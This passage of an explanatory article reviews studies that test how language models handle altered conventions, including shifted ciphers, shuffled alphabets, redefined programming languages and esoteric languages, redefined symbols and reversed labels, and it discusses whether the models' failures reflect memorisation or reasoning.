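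This raised GPT-4's average accuracy across the 25 shifts to 32%, from zero on most shifts with immediate answers. So GPT-4 could decode rare shifts some of the time, which the earlier scores had hidden. Its remaining errors fell into a pattern with three parts:

- Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, then recovered for the largest shifts. A shift of 25 takes 25 steps backward but only one step forward, so the least work needed for a shift of $n$ is $\min(n, 26-n)$ steps. This is what we would expect from a real procedure with some chance of error at each step.
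- Accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, which needs the most steps of all. Here the likely cause is memorisation, because rot-13 is so common.
- Accuracy was higher when the answer was a common word than when it was nonsense. For rot-13, GPT-4 scored 70% on the most probable words and 26% on the least probable strings.

In a statistical model, the number of steps, the frequency of the shift and the probability of the answer each contributed separately to GPT-4's accuracy. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that step-by-step answers involve both memorisation and an unreliable kind of reasoning.

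Some of GPT-4's unreliability apparently came from learning two decoding methods and mixing them up. Moving each letter back 20 places or forward 6 will decode rot-20, but GPT-4 sometimes moved letters back 6. It often made this kind of error with shifts of 20 to 23.

The researchers also compared the letters in GPT-4's written steps with its final answer. If the steps produce S, T, A and Z, the answer should be "STAZ", but a model biased toward familiar words may write "STAY". The table combines their counts for 100 strings of each type.

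| Shift | Type of answer | Written steps all correct (%) | Final answer correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-4 | Common word | 26 | 53 |
| Rot-4 | Nonsense | 21 | 8 |
| Rot-13 | Common word | 16 | 70 |
| Rot-13 | Nonsense | 16 | 26 |

GPT-4's written steps were less accurate on rot-13 than on rot-4, as expected if larger shifts are harder, but its final answers were more accurate on rot-13. That advantage came entirely from answers that didn't match the written steps. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 could reach an answer in rot-13 either through the steps or directly from the coded word, but in rot-4 only through the steps. They also report that final answers were generally less accurate than the steps, so these two shifts may not be typical.

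The second route can't consist only of remembered words. GPT-4 gave the right answer after wrong steps for 19 of the 100 nonsense strings in rot-13, compared with one in rot-4. It is unlikely to have seen the coded forms of strings like "xcbrouw", so it had probably learned which letter stands for which in rot-13. That knowledge is more general than memorised messages because it works on any rot-13 text, but it doesn't help with other shifts. Similarly, a base-10 addition table would work for any base-10 numbers but not for other bases.

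A model can also get most letters right and still score low on whole strings. If errors on each of the seven letters were independent, a model that got 16% of strings fully right would get about 77% of letters right, while random guessing would get about 4% of letters right.

### The same cipher with numbers

Prabhakar and colleagues then removed the letters. They numbered the alphabet from 0 to 25, so that "fgnl" became 5, 6, 13, 11, and asked GPT-4 to shift the numbers back by 13 to get 18, 19, 0, 24, the positions of the letters in "stay". The solved example gave the formula:

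$$\text{new position} = (\text{given position} - \text{shift}) \bmod 26$$

Here "mod 26" means wrapping round, so that $5-13=-8$ becomes 18. GPT-4 was nearly perfect across the shifts, with no special advantage for 13.

Prabhakar and colleagues take this as proof that GPT-4 had the reasoning abilities needed to decode any shift cipher. GPT-4 could certainly do the arithmetic, but the number version, unlike the letter version, supplies a formula and doesn't require knowing where each letter comes in the alphabet. A person might also do better with subtraction than by counting back through the alphabet from Q.

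An intermediate version of the prompt helps to separate these explanations. It kept the letters but listed each one's position and used the same formula, so GPT-4 only had to look up a number, subtract, and look up a letter. GPT-4 did better than when it shifted letters directly, so part of the original difficulty was moving through the alphabet. But it still scored lower than it did on pure numbers, and it still did best on rot-13. Since the arithmetic is no easier for 13 than for 12, that advantage must come from experience with the cipher, even though the prompt spelled out a method that worked for every shift.

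When GPT-4 was told to work through the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter, its accuracy fell back to about the level of immediate answers. But putting wrong letters in the solved example made little difference. GPT-4 seems to have needed to write out its own intermediate results, and to have used the example mainly as a guide to format.

### OpenAI's o1

Reasoning models produce such steps without being asked. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the 2023 tests on o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model. The gaps between common and rare variants almost disappeared. On acronyms, GPT-4 had scored 76% with first letters and 3% with second letters, while o1-preview scored 100% and 99.9%. It also did about equally well on both versions of the cipher, Pig Latin, formula and sorting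 tasks.

Scores close to 100% can hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. In one, every word to be sorted began with "i", so the model had to compare later letters. On this version, o1-preview did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. In the other, they compared the rot-13 cipher with the rarer rot-12 and varied how probable the answers were. The model did about equally well on both ciphers when the answers were ordinary sentences, but worse on rot-12 when they were improbable ones.

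OpenAI hides o1's reasoning but reports how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it contains. For ciphers and acronyms, o1-preview used far more tokens on the rare variant than on the common one, even where its accuracy was the same. For the other three tasks, it used about the same number on both. Measuring only accuracy would therefore have missed part of the effect, because a model can close the gap between the default and altered versions of a task by reasoning for longer.

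The effect of answer probability remained much clearer. In the cipher test, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 92% on the most probable sentences to 47% on the least probable, compared with 51% to 13% for GPT-4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that o1 may favour probable text both when it writes its reasoning and when it chooses between lines of reasoning. These results are from 2024 and cover only a preview version, so they show what changed with the first step to reasoning models but don't show how today's models perform.

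### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Another group of experiments changes the order of the alphabet in letter-string analogies, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed as a simple way to study how people draw analogies. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter was replaced by the next one in the alphabet. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 university students on most types of these problems, and concluded that it had developed an ability to reason by analogy.

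A model could have learned such patterns from the many alphabetical sequences on the web. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) therefore moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet and printed the new order in the prompt. In one alphabet, b and u are swapped, so b comes after t. If a u c d changes to a u c e, then q r s t should change to q r s b, not q r s u. In other problems, they replaced the letters with an ordered list of symbols.

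Lewis and Mitchell gave these problems to 263 people recruited online and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without step-by-step prompting. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet. The models' accuracy fell sharply as the alphabet became less familiar, and fell most with symbols. Lewis and Mitchell also checked the models' comprehension by asking for the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabet. The models generally did well, so most could follow the new order at least that far.

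Harder problems added more differences between the example and the question, such as doubling every letter or reversing the sequence. The table gives average accuracy across all the alphabets tested, including the normal one.

| | Simplest problems (%) | One added difference (%) | Two (%) | Three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4 | 35.8 | 31.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3 | 48.8 | 33.3 | 19.4 | 16.0 |
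| GPT-3.5 | 35.0 | 17.5 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 | 45.2 | 27.1 | 21.9 | 19.5 |

The contrast between people and models is clear only in the first column, where the problems are easy and people coped with the unfamiliar alphabet but the models did not. With one added difference, people's accuracy also fell substantially when symbols replaced letters. GPT-3 looks close to people in that column partly because it did not attempt the symbol problems. With three added differences, people and models did badly in every alphabet, so changing the alphabet had little effect.

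Lewis and Mitchell found a similar contrast in number puzzles, where the solver fills the gap in a three-by-three grid by finding a pattern. The gap is normally at the bottom right. When they moved it, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose slightly, from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could still locate the gap in all nine positions of a simple grid. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected GPT-4's or people's accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols are not always a problem for models. The symbols' order carried no information in these grids, unlike in the alphabet problems, which depended on it.

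### Is the difficulty only counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) had already answered an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell, *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, and a similar critique by Damian Hodel and Jevin West. Their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, accepted that models do worse with a shuffled alphabet but disputed the reason. They argue that to solve these problems, a model has to work out each letter's position in the new list, which requires counting. Language models are known to count badly, so a model might fail even if it can reason by analogy.

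One test let GPT-4 write and run code. The problems used a fully shuffled alphabet and moved letters by either one or two places. GPT-4 usually chose to write a short program that looked up each letter's position, and then worked out the rule from those positions, although nobody had told it that positions were important. For comparison, 99 people tried the one-place problems and 97 others tried the two-place problems.

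Without code, GPT-4 did significantly worse than people. Webb and colleagues found no significant difference between people and GPT-4 with code, but with only 60 problems of each kind, their comparison could have missed a moderate one. The study's error counts imply that GPT-4 with code solved 40 of 60 one-place problems (67%) and 30 of 60 two-place problems (50%).

Many of the remaining errors were reasonable because they followed another rule that fit the example. For instance, x k l y w might change to x y l k w, which puts the letters in the order of the shuffled alphabet but also swaps the second and fourth letters. A solver who applies the swap to a new string can give an answer that is counted as wrong. Such alternative rules accounted for 23 of GPT-4's 50 errors (46%), compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

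The best evidence for the counting explanation comes from problems that extended a sequence by skipping a letter. GPT-4 got nine out of ten wrong, each time assuming a gap of one between letters, and used code to measure the gap only in the one it got right. Webb and colleagues also tried a newly shuffled alphabet and got almost the same results, so GPT-4 had probably not seen the problems in training.

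The comparison between GPT-4 with and without code has a flaw, however. Without code, GPT-4 was told to give only the answer, while with code it was free to reason at length and usually did. Some of the improvement may have come from writing out steps, as it did with ciphers, rather than from more accurate counting.

Difficulty with counting is a plausible explanation when a letter moves two places, but less so when it moves one. For a one-place move, a solver only has to find the letter in the printed alphabet and read off the next one, which the models in Lewis and Mitchell's comprehension check could generally do. Their simplest problems all used one-place moves, and the models still did much worse with unfamiliar alphabets.

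Even if counting is the whole explanation, the normal alphabet poses the same problem, and the models managed there without code, presumably because they had memorized that m follows l. If so, Webb and colleagues may be right that GPT-4 could find the analogy once it had the positions, and Lewis and Mitchell are right that its success in the normal alphabet depended partly on knowledge that did not carry over. Letting GPT-4 write out its steps but not use code would help show how much of the difficulty was counting.

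## Can models program when the language's rules are changed?

GPT-4 did better on the letter puzzles when it could write Python, but Python has its own conventions. For example, it numbers list items from 0, so `x[1]` means the second item. Wu and colleagues invented ThonPy, a language that matches Python except that it numbers them from 1. They asked models to work out what ThonPy programs would output and to write ThonPy programs.

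### Counting from 1

Suppose a program sorts the list ["ab", "ba"] by `x[1]`. In Python, `x[1]` is the second letter, which is b in "ab" and a in "ba", so the result is ["ba", "ab"]. In ThonPy, `x[1]` is the first letter, so the strings are already in order and the result is ["ab", "ba"]. Sorting works the same way in both languages, and only the letter being compared differs.

The programs came from HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 short Python exercises with tests for checking solutions. The table gives GPT-4's scores. GPT-4 worked step by step when predicting outputs, and the scores for writing programs count only its first attempt at each problem.

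| Task | Problems | Python (%) | ThonPy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a program's output | 113 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 48.7 |
| Write a program, where the indexing matters | 53 | 82.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| Write a program, all problems | 164 | 87.4 | 68.2 | 19.2 |

GPT-4 scored 90.9% on the comprehension check, so it had mostly understood the rule. But it correctly predicted the output of only 28 of the 113 programs, compared with 83 in Python.

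Occasional slips could add up, though. If GPT-4 applied the new rule correctly in 91% of item look-ups, eleven look-ups per program would be enough to lower a score of 73.5% to about 26%, and a short loop can easily involve that many. Such a drop would be consistent with a model that can count from 1 but keeps slipping back to counting from 0.

When GPT-4 wrote programs, the gap was more than twice as large on the 53 problems where indexing matters as on the full set. Judging from the scores, its accuracy on the other 111 problems also fell, from about 90% to about 81%. It may have adjusted code that needed no change, or used list positions unnecessarily.

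ThonPy's rule is no more complicated than Python's, but an experienced Python programmer would probably make some of the same mistakes at first because ThonPy otherwise looks like Python.

### Swapping the names of two functions

Python lets programmers reassign the names of its built-in functions. Normally, `len` returns the length of an object and `print` displays an object. The line `len, print = print, len` swaps the two names, so displaying the length of `x` then requires `len(print(x))` instead of the usual `print(len(x))`.

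Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, tested whether models adjust when a programming language's built-in names are swapped. They took 1,000 functions from public code on GitHub and put a line before each one that swapped two of the built-in names it used. They then compared the probability each model gave to the function's original body, which was now wrong, with the probability it gave to a corrected body with the two names exchanged. Random guessing would be right half the time. Every model they scored this way, including versions of GPT-3 and Meta's OPT, always preferred the wrong version.

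In the OPT and GPT-3 families, larger models preferred the wrong version more strongly. Size made little difference in CodeGen, a family of models for writing code. OpenAI's Codex models, also built for code, seemed to improve with size, but the comparison included only two.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute the failures to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on which words often appear together rather than on what the code means. In ordinary Python, `print(len(` is common and `len(print(` is very rare. A larger model learns these patterns more precisely, so it may rate the unusual code as even less probable, and one line at the top of the prompt may not do much to offset this.

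Difficulty is a poor explanation for the failures, because a model could answer correctly by writing the usual code and swapping two words. Memorisation of particular programs is a more plausible alternative. The wrong version was the function's original text, which some models may have seen in training, while the corrected version was new. Memorisation could also explain some of the trend with size, because larger models tend to memorise more of their training text.

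The researchers also showed both versions to chat models and asked them to pick the correct one. Two Claude models were right 10% to 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less than 4%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the models consistently favored the familiar answer, like the GPT-4 judges that favored base-10 working in base-9 sums. In a few conversations, the researchers hinted at the solution, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 still failed to produce the right code. The main tests had no comprehension check, so we can't tell whether the models failed to detect the swap or detected it but failed to apply it.

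### When plus means minus

More recent tests change what a language's symbols mean. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, used a small language based on C and put its complete rules in the prompt, including a formal definition of each operation. One altered version swaps the meanings of plus and minus, so that 2+2 is 0, and does the same for multiplication and division, "less than" and "greater than", and "and" and "or". These rules conflict with the model's habits. Another version replaces the familiar symbols with characters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script, which rarely appears in training data, so the model has few habits to rely on.

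The researchers asked 11 models for the final value of each variable in a program. Scores were as high as 90% under the normal rules, but fell by as much as 40 to 60 points when the rules changed and the programs became more complicated. Those drops combine the effects of the new rules and the added complexity. Half of the programs written by people had 19 lines or fewer, while the typical randomly generated program had nearly 800.

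The unfamiliar script also lengthened the models' input, because their tokenizers split each rare character into several tokens. The median length of the human-written programs rose from 81 tokens to 142. This extra length may have caused some of the models' difficulty with the new symbols.

Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, removed this problem by choosing symbols that take up one token each. They also asked the models an easier question, whether a program would run and, if not, which rule it would break. When multiplication and division swap symbols, for example, `x / 0` is a harmless multiplication and `x * 0` is a forbidden division by zero. The models no longer had to report every variable's value, but they still did especially poorly under the altered rules. This suggests that the earlier failures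 were not caused only by having to give a complicated answer. The study tested only open-source models, so its results may not apply to the strongest commercial ones.

These tests are also harder than ThonPy in that they change many rules. Each new rule is as simple as the one it replaces, but a person would have to keep consulting the list. None of the newer studies described here repeats the ThonPy test on a 2026 model, so they don't show how large a gap a single changed rule would now cause.

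### Five languages that are awkward on purpose

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) changed almost everything about the language at once by testing models on five esoteric languages, which programmers invent as jokes or challenges and almost nobody uses for real work. The table gives each language's number of public GitHub projects, counted by topic label, and the best score any model achieved with any of five prompting methods. Python has about 685,000 projects by the same count.

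| Language | How it works | GitHub projects | Best score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands move along a row of memory cells and change them | 2,028 | 6.2 |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks count as code | 125 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | Execution moves around a two-dimensional grid of characters | 86 | 11.2 |
| Unlambda | Programs combine a few basic functions, with no variables | 25 | 1.2 |
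| Shakespeare | Programs are plays, and the dialogue does the calculations | 11 | 2.5 |

The 80 problems range from adding two numbers to standard algorithms such as finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. A program counted as correct only if it produced exactly the right output on all six tests. In Python and JavaScript, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80. In the esoteric languages, even with documentation in the prompt, no model solved any problem outside the easiest 20. GPT-5.4 had the best result, solving nine of the 80 problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98 when it could revise each program up to five times after seeing how it had failed.

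In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the models usually wrote valid code that did the wrong thing. In Whitespace, they wrote visible characters, including the marks that normally surround code in a chat reply, even when told not to. They seem to have followed a habit from ordinary programming instead of the explicit rule.

Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 points on average. In a 2025 study by Michael Wang and colleagues, which Sharma and Chopra discuss, examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%. A model can presumably reuse more of what it knows when the new language resembles a familiar one.

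The small effect of examples in EsoLang-Bench is odd, however. An appendix lists the examples by number, and all of them are also test problems. A model that copied three answers would score 3.8%, yet every model scored zero in Whitespace with examples. Either the experiment differed from this description, or the models could not copy even a short Whitespace program from the prompt, and that failure would be little evidence about their reasoning.

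### Are the languages unfamiliar or just hard?

An earlier abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* claimed that high scores on ordinary coding tests "increasingly reflect memorization rather than genuine reasoning". The abstract of the May 2026 version drops that sentence and presents the benchmark as a test of how well models handle unfamiliar languages. Even this more modest interpretation requires separating the effects of unfamiliarity from those of difficulty, because the languages are also difficult by design.

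All five esoteric languages can in principle express any program that Python can, but the programs aren't equally easy to write. Adding two integers takes one short line in Python. A Brainfuck program receives its input one character at a time, so it has to turn the digits into numbers, handle any minus signs, add the numbers and convert the result back into digits, all without named variables. The 89-point gap between Python and the best esoteric result is therefore not comparable to the ThonPy gap, which came from changing one rule.

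Sharma and Chopra anticipate this objection. They argue that difficulty alone does not push AI systems down to single-digit scores, since such systems have solved mathematical olympiad problems and improved on long-standing algorithms. The comparison is not very convincing, because those were hard problems expressed in familiar notation, and they don't show how hard it is to sort a list in Brainfuck. Sharma and Chopra concede that to reach a firm conclusion about the cause, researchers would need to invent a language of matched complexity and deliberately vary how much of it models see in training.

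They also report no scores from people. One of them did write working solutions to most of the problems from the same documentation, which shows the tasks are possible. But he could run and fix his programs as he went, while a model in the basic test had to write the whole program without running it.

The number of GitHub projects doesn't predict the scores well either. Sharma and Chopra group Befunge-98 with Brainfuck as relatively well represented and put Whitespace among the rarest languages. By their own count, Befunge-98 has fewer projects than Whitespace, but the models did best in Befunge-98 and solved no problems in Whitespace.

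### What happens when models can run their code

According to the EsoLang-Bench website, coding agents, which can run programs and edit files, were about twice as accurate as models that only received prompts. Codex, an OpenAI agent that shares its name with the older models, achieved the best result, 13.8% in Brainfuck.

A June 2026 follow-up by Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, got very different results. They gave six agents the same 80 problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. The agents could run their code any number of times, keep files from one problem to the next, and submit up to three solutions per problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

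| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 |

GPT-5.4 had scored between 0% and 11.2% on these languages in the earlier tests, so better training can't explain its near-perfect scores here. It could evidently learn enough about each language to solve the problems when it had tools and a way to test its work. Whitespace was the easiest of the four languages for every agent, although no model had solved any Whitespace problems in the earlier tests. Brainfuck was much harder for most agents despite having about 16 times as many GitHub projects, which suggests that a language's design matters more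 here than its rarity.

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly, a strategy the researchers call metaprogramming. When Opus 4.6 had to add two integers in Brainfuck, it first wrote a 1,884-character program directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed every test. In Python, it could name memory cells and reuse a routine for carrying digits, neither of which Brainfuck supports.

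Sharma and colleagues then required the agents to write Brainfuck directly. Opus 4.6 solved 27 problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79. The agents kept most of the benefit when they could generate the code with JavaScript or Rust instead of Python, so the benefit came from having some familiar language to work in.

Telling weaker agents about the strategy was not enough. Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems both with and without written advice to use it. A small library of working Python helpers, with no solutions to the test problems, raised its score to 64. With the library, GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 53, but Haiku 4.5 went only from 4 to 7. Haiku also stayed near the bottom no matter how many times it could run its code.

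Generating Brainfuck from Python resembles solving a base-9 sum by converting it to base 10. The method is legitimate, since human programmers also work in a more familiar language when they use a compiler, but a score of 98.8% doesn't show that GPT-5.4 can reason fluently in Brainfuck. The scores for writing Brainfuck directly are better evidence of that. The two agents solved 27 and 29 problems, so both must have solved at least a few outside the easiest 20. No model had solved any of those from a prompt alone, though both agents still failed nearly two-thirds of the set.

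## Can models keep to redefined symbols, changed facts and unusual answer forms?

Programming languages define their symbols explicitly, but most questions rely on unstated meanings and facts, such as that π is about 3.14 or that Paris is the capital of France. A prompt can change these too, and the change is often easy to apply. If a user redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, the answer is 4. When a model answers 3, it is probably not because the question is difficult.

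### Redefining π as 462

The π question comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the eleven winning entries. One of them, Redefine, has 1,244 questions that give a familiar symbol or word a new meaning. Each question has one answer that fits the new meaning and one that fits the old, and the answer the model rates more probable counts as its choice. People who checked a sample of the questions always agreed with the intended answers.

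McKenzie and colleagues compared models of different sizes within several series, such as GPT-3 and OPT. In every series, the largest model did worse than the smallest. The smallest models all scored above the 50% expected from guessing, but in over half the series the largest model did no better than guessing. The researchers think that larger models rely more on what they learned from pretraining text, and so give less weight to a prompt that contradicts it.

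Such trends don't always continue. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the contest's eleven winning tasks. The largest PaLM model took about five times as much computation to train as any model in the original contest. On six of the tasks, accuracy fell at first as model size increased, then rose. The six included Memo Trap, which asks for a famous saying with a new ending, such as "Absence makes the heart grow heavy", but not Redefine. The table gives accuracy by model size, in billions of parameters (the connection strengths that training adjusts).

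| Task | Help in the prompt | 1 | 8 | 62 | 540 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | None | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Redefine | None | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| Redefine | One solved example | 64.8 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| Redefine | One example with written steps | 47.8 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 71.4 |

Wei and colleagues speculate that each task contains an easier, distracting task. In Redefine, this is answering with the usual meaning. A medium-sized model can do the distracting task, while a large enough model can ignore it and do the real one. If so, even the largest PaLM model was not large enough for Redefine.

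The smallest model's 71.5% probably doesn't reflect skill, though. In the π question, the right answer appears in the prompt as the first digit of 462, and the wrong answer doesn't appear at all. A model that tends to repeat what it has just read would often be right by accident, and one that has never learned the value of π can't be misled by it. Accuracy may therefore fall with size because larger models are more inclined to use a symbol's usual meaning, not because they are less able to use new definitions.

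One solved example raised the largest model's score by 25 points, so the model could use new meanings more often than it did without one. But it still got about three in ten questions wrong. An example with written steps raised its score only to 71.4%, about what the smallest model scored with no help. The last row is not strictly comparable with the others, because the model had to write its answer instead of choosing between two.

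In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) gave new values to physical constants and units of measurement and again found that larger models did worse, and with more false confidence. Prompt wording and answer format affected the results, but neither stopped models from falling back on memorised values. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found a similar pattern with swapped Python names. None of these studies tested models from 2026, so they don't show whether the largest current models still have the problem.

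### Writing "negative" for a positive review

We can also keep the question the same and change the words the model must answer with. In *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) told models which word to use for each label in tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive or negative (a verbalizer is a rule that matches labels to words). Under natural instructions, the model had to answer "positive", "1" or "yes" for a positive review. Under neutral instructions, it had to use an unrelated word, such as "foo" or "lake". Unnatural instructions reversed the usual answers, so the model had to answer "negative", "0" or "no" for a positive review.

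The tests used nine sets of questions with two possible answers. For each choice of words, they used 100 questions from each set and included no solved examples in the prompt.

The neutral words serve as a control because writing "foo" for a positive review takes the same extra step as writing "negative". In both cases, the model has to judge the review and then convert its judgement into a different word. GPT-4 and ChatGPT did almost as well with neutral words as with natural ones. With unnatural words, GPT-4's average accuracy was 15.7 points lower than with natural ones, and ChatGPT's was 11.8 points lower. The extra step therefore explains little of the drop, most of which probably comes from the conflict with what the words usually mean.

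Both models had the most trouble when label names were swapped, such as "positive" with "negative". They averaged about 50% on these questions, no better than guessing, but the effect varied widely between datasets. GPT-4's score fell by only 5 points on film reviews but by 99 points on SICK, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence either implies or contradicts the other.

GPT-4 lost 99 points, so it must have scored at least 99% with the usual labels and at most 1% with the swapped ones. A model that could not judge the sentence pairs would have scored about 50%. GPT-4 almost certainly judged them correctly and then used "entailment" and "contradiction" with their usual meanings, against its instructions. Swapping the two words in its answers would have corrected nearly all of them. Very few results on changed conventions are this hard to attribute to task difficulty.

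It is less clear why the same model handled swapped labels on reviews. Li and colleagues suggest that judging a review takes less reasoning than comparing two sentences, but their other results only partly fit this explanation. Both ChatGPT and GPT-4 handled swapped labels when judging whether two questions were duplicates, but only GPT-4 did so on a similar test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The researchers accept that the type of task can't be the whole explanation.

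Step-by-step prompting helped a great deal with sentence pairs and raised the average scores of GPT-4 and ChatGPT well above chance. GPT-4 still scored 24.3 points lower than it did with ordinary labels, and ChatGPT scored 16.8 points lower. The largest open models in the study scored below chance even with step-by-step prompting, so they were still using the familiar labels more often than not.

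### Reversed labels shown by example

A prompt can also reverse the labels without saying so. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) put 16 solved examples per label in the prompt and reversed the labels of some or all of them. They then asked a new question and scored the model's answer against the normal label. A model that followed the reversed examples would therefore score below 50%, and one that followed them every time would score zero.

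OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with normal examples and 22.5% when the labels in all the examples were reversed. These questions have only two possible labels, so if the model always gave one of them, about 77.5% of its answers followed the reversed pattern. That is about 13 points below its normal score, a small gap compared with many of those in arithmetic and programming. Smaller models mostly kept giving the usual labels, whatever the examples showed.

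Larger models were better at overriding a habit in this experiment but worse in Redefine. One likely reason is the amount of evidence in the prompt. Redefine gives the new meaning in one sentence, whereas the prompt here shows the reversed pattern 32 times. PaLM's results on Redefine support this explanation, since a single example removed the decline in performance with size. A small model might also answer a Redefine question correctly by accident, by repeating a digit from 462, but this is unlikely to happen with reversed labels.

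Jerry Wei and colleagues also compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, the same models after instruction tuning, which is extra training on tasks phrased as instructions. PaLM's score with fully reversed examples fell as low as 31%, so it followed about 69% of the reversals. Flan-PaLM never followed them more often than chance, but it was better at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points for the smallest size. Instruction tuning apparently made the models better at learning labels from examples, but also more likely to keep to the usual ones. It need not always make models keep to the usual labels, because text-davinci-002, which did follow reversed labels, belongs to a family that OpenAI had also tuned to follow instructions.

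In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), researchers trained models on tasks whose labels they had replaced with arbitrary symbols. These models followed reversed labels much better than instruction-tuned models of the same size, although the extra training had included no reversed labels. On some tasks they did much better than chance, which no instruction-tuned model had managed. The instruction-tuned models probably struggled with reversed labels because they had learned to expect labels to have their usual meanings, not because they couldn't learn a new pairing of inputs and labels.

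Newer small models also struggle with reversed labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that these models followed reversed examples only 51.6% of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another. The examples disrupted the models' normal answers without teaching them the reversed rule.

### Nine ways to change a sum

In label experiments, the model has to change only one word. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to arithmetic, where a change can affect how the model must read a sum, how it must report the result, or both. The study takes simple calculations such as 15+4 from a set of school maths problems and applies one of nine rules to each. The table shows what happens to 123+10, which normally equals 133.

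| Rule | New answer |
|---|---|
| Read + as × | 1,230 |
| Swap the digits 1 and 2 | 133 |
| Reverse the digits of every number | 223 |
| Move the last digit of every number to the front | 331 |
| Add 5 to the result | 138 |
| Change the sign of the result | −133 |
| Divide the result by 11 and give the remainder | 1 |
| Replace the first number with the cosine of 60° | 10.5 |
| Write the result in base 8 | 205 |

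The rules that rearrange digits apply twice, first to the numbers being added and then to their sum. If the rule is to reverse digits, 123+10 becomes 321+01, which equals 322, and reversing that gives 223. If the rule is to swap 1 and 2, 123+10 becomes 213+20, which equals 233, and swapping again gives 133, the same as the ordinary answer. Such matches are common enough that a model that ignored the rules would score about 20%.

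The researchers gave models the rule in words, or up to 512 solved examples, or both. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Neither | 512 examples | Rule | Rule and 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.8 | 87.2 | 83.7 | 96.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 18.9 | 65.2 | 83.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 47.2 | 71.4 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8 | 51.1 | 81.7 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.0 | 38.7 | 63.5 | 72.2 |

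Most models did better with the rule alone than with hundreds of examples of it. GPT-5, a reasoning model, was the exception. With the rule alone, it got 16.3% of the sums wrong, though it would presumably get nearly all of them right under the normal rules. Adding examples cut its error rate to 3.6%.

Some of those errors may come from unclear rules. For changes of base, the prompt gave only the new numeral system, such as base 8. O'Brien and colleagues meant that the model should add in base 10 and convert the result, so 15+4 should give 19 and then 23. A reader could also take 15 and 4 to be base-8 numbers, which gives 21. The general instructions also required answers in "decimal numbers only", which seems to rule out base 8. Examples would show both how to read the numbers and how to write the answer, which may be one reason they helped GPT-5 so much. The rule-only scores therefore probably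 understate what the models could do.

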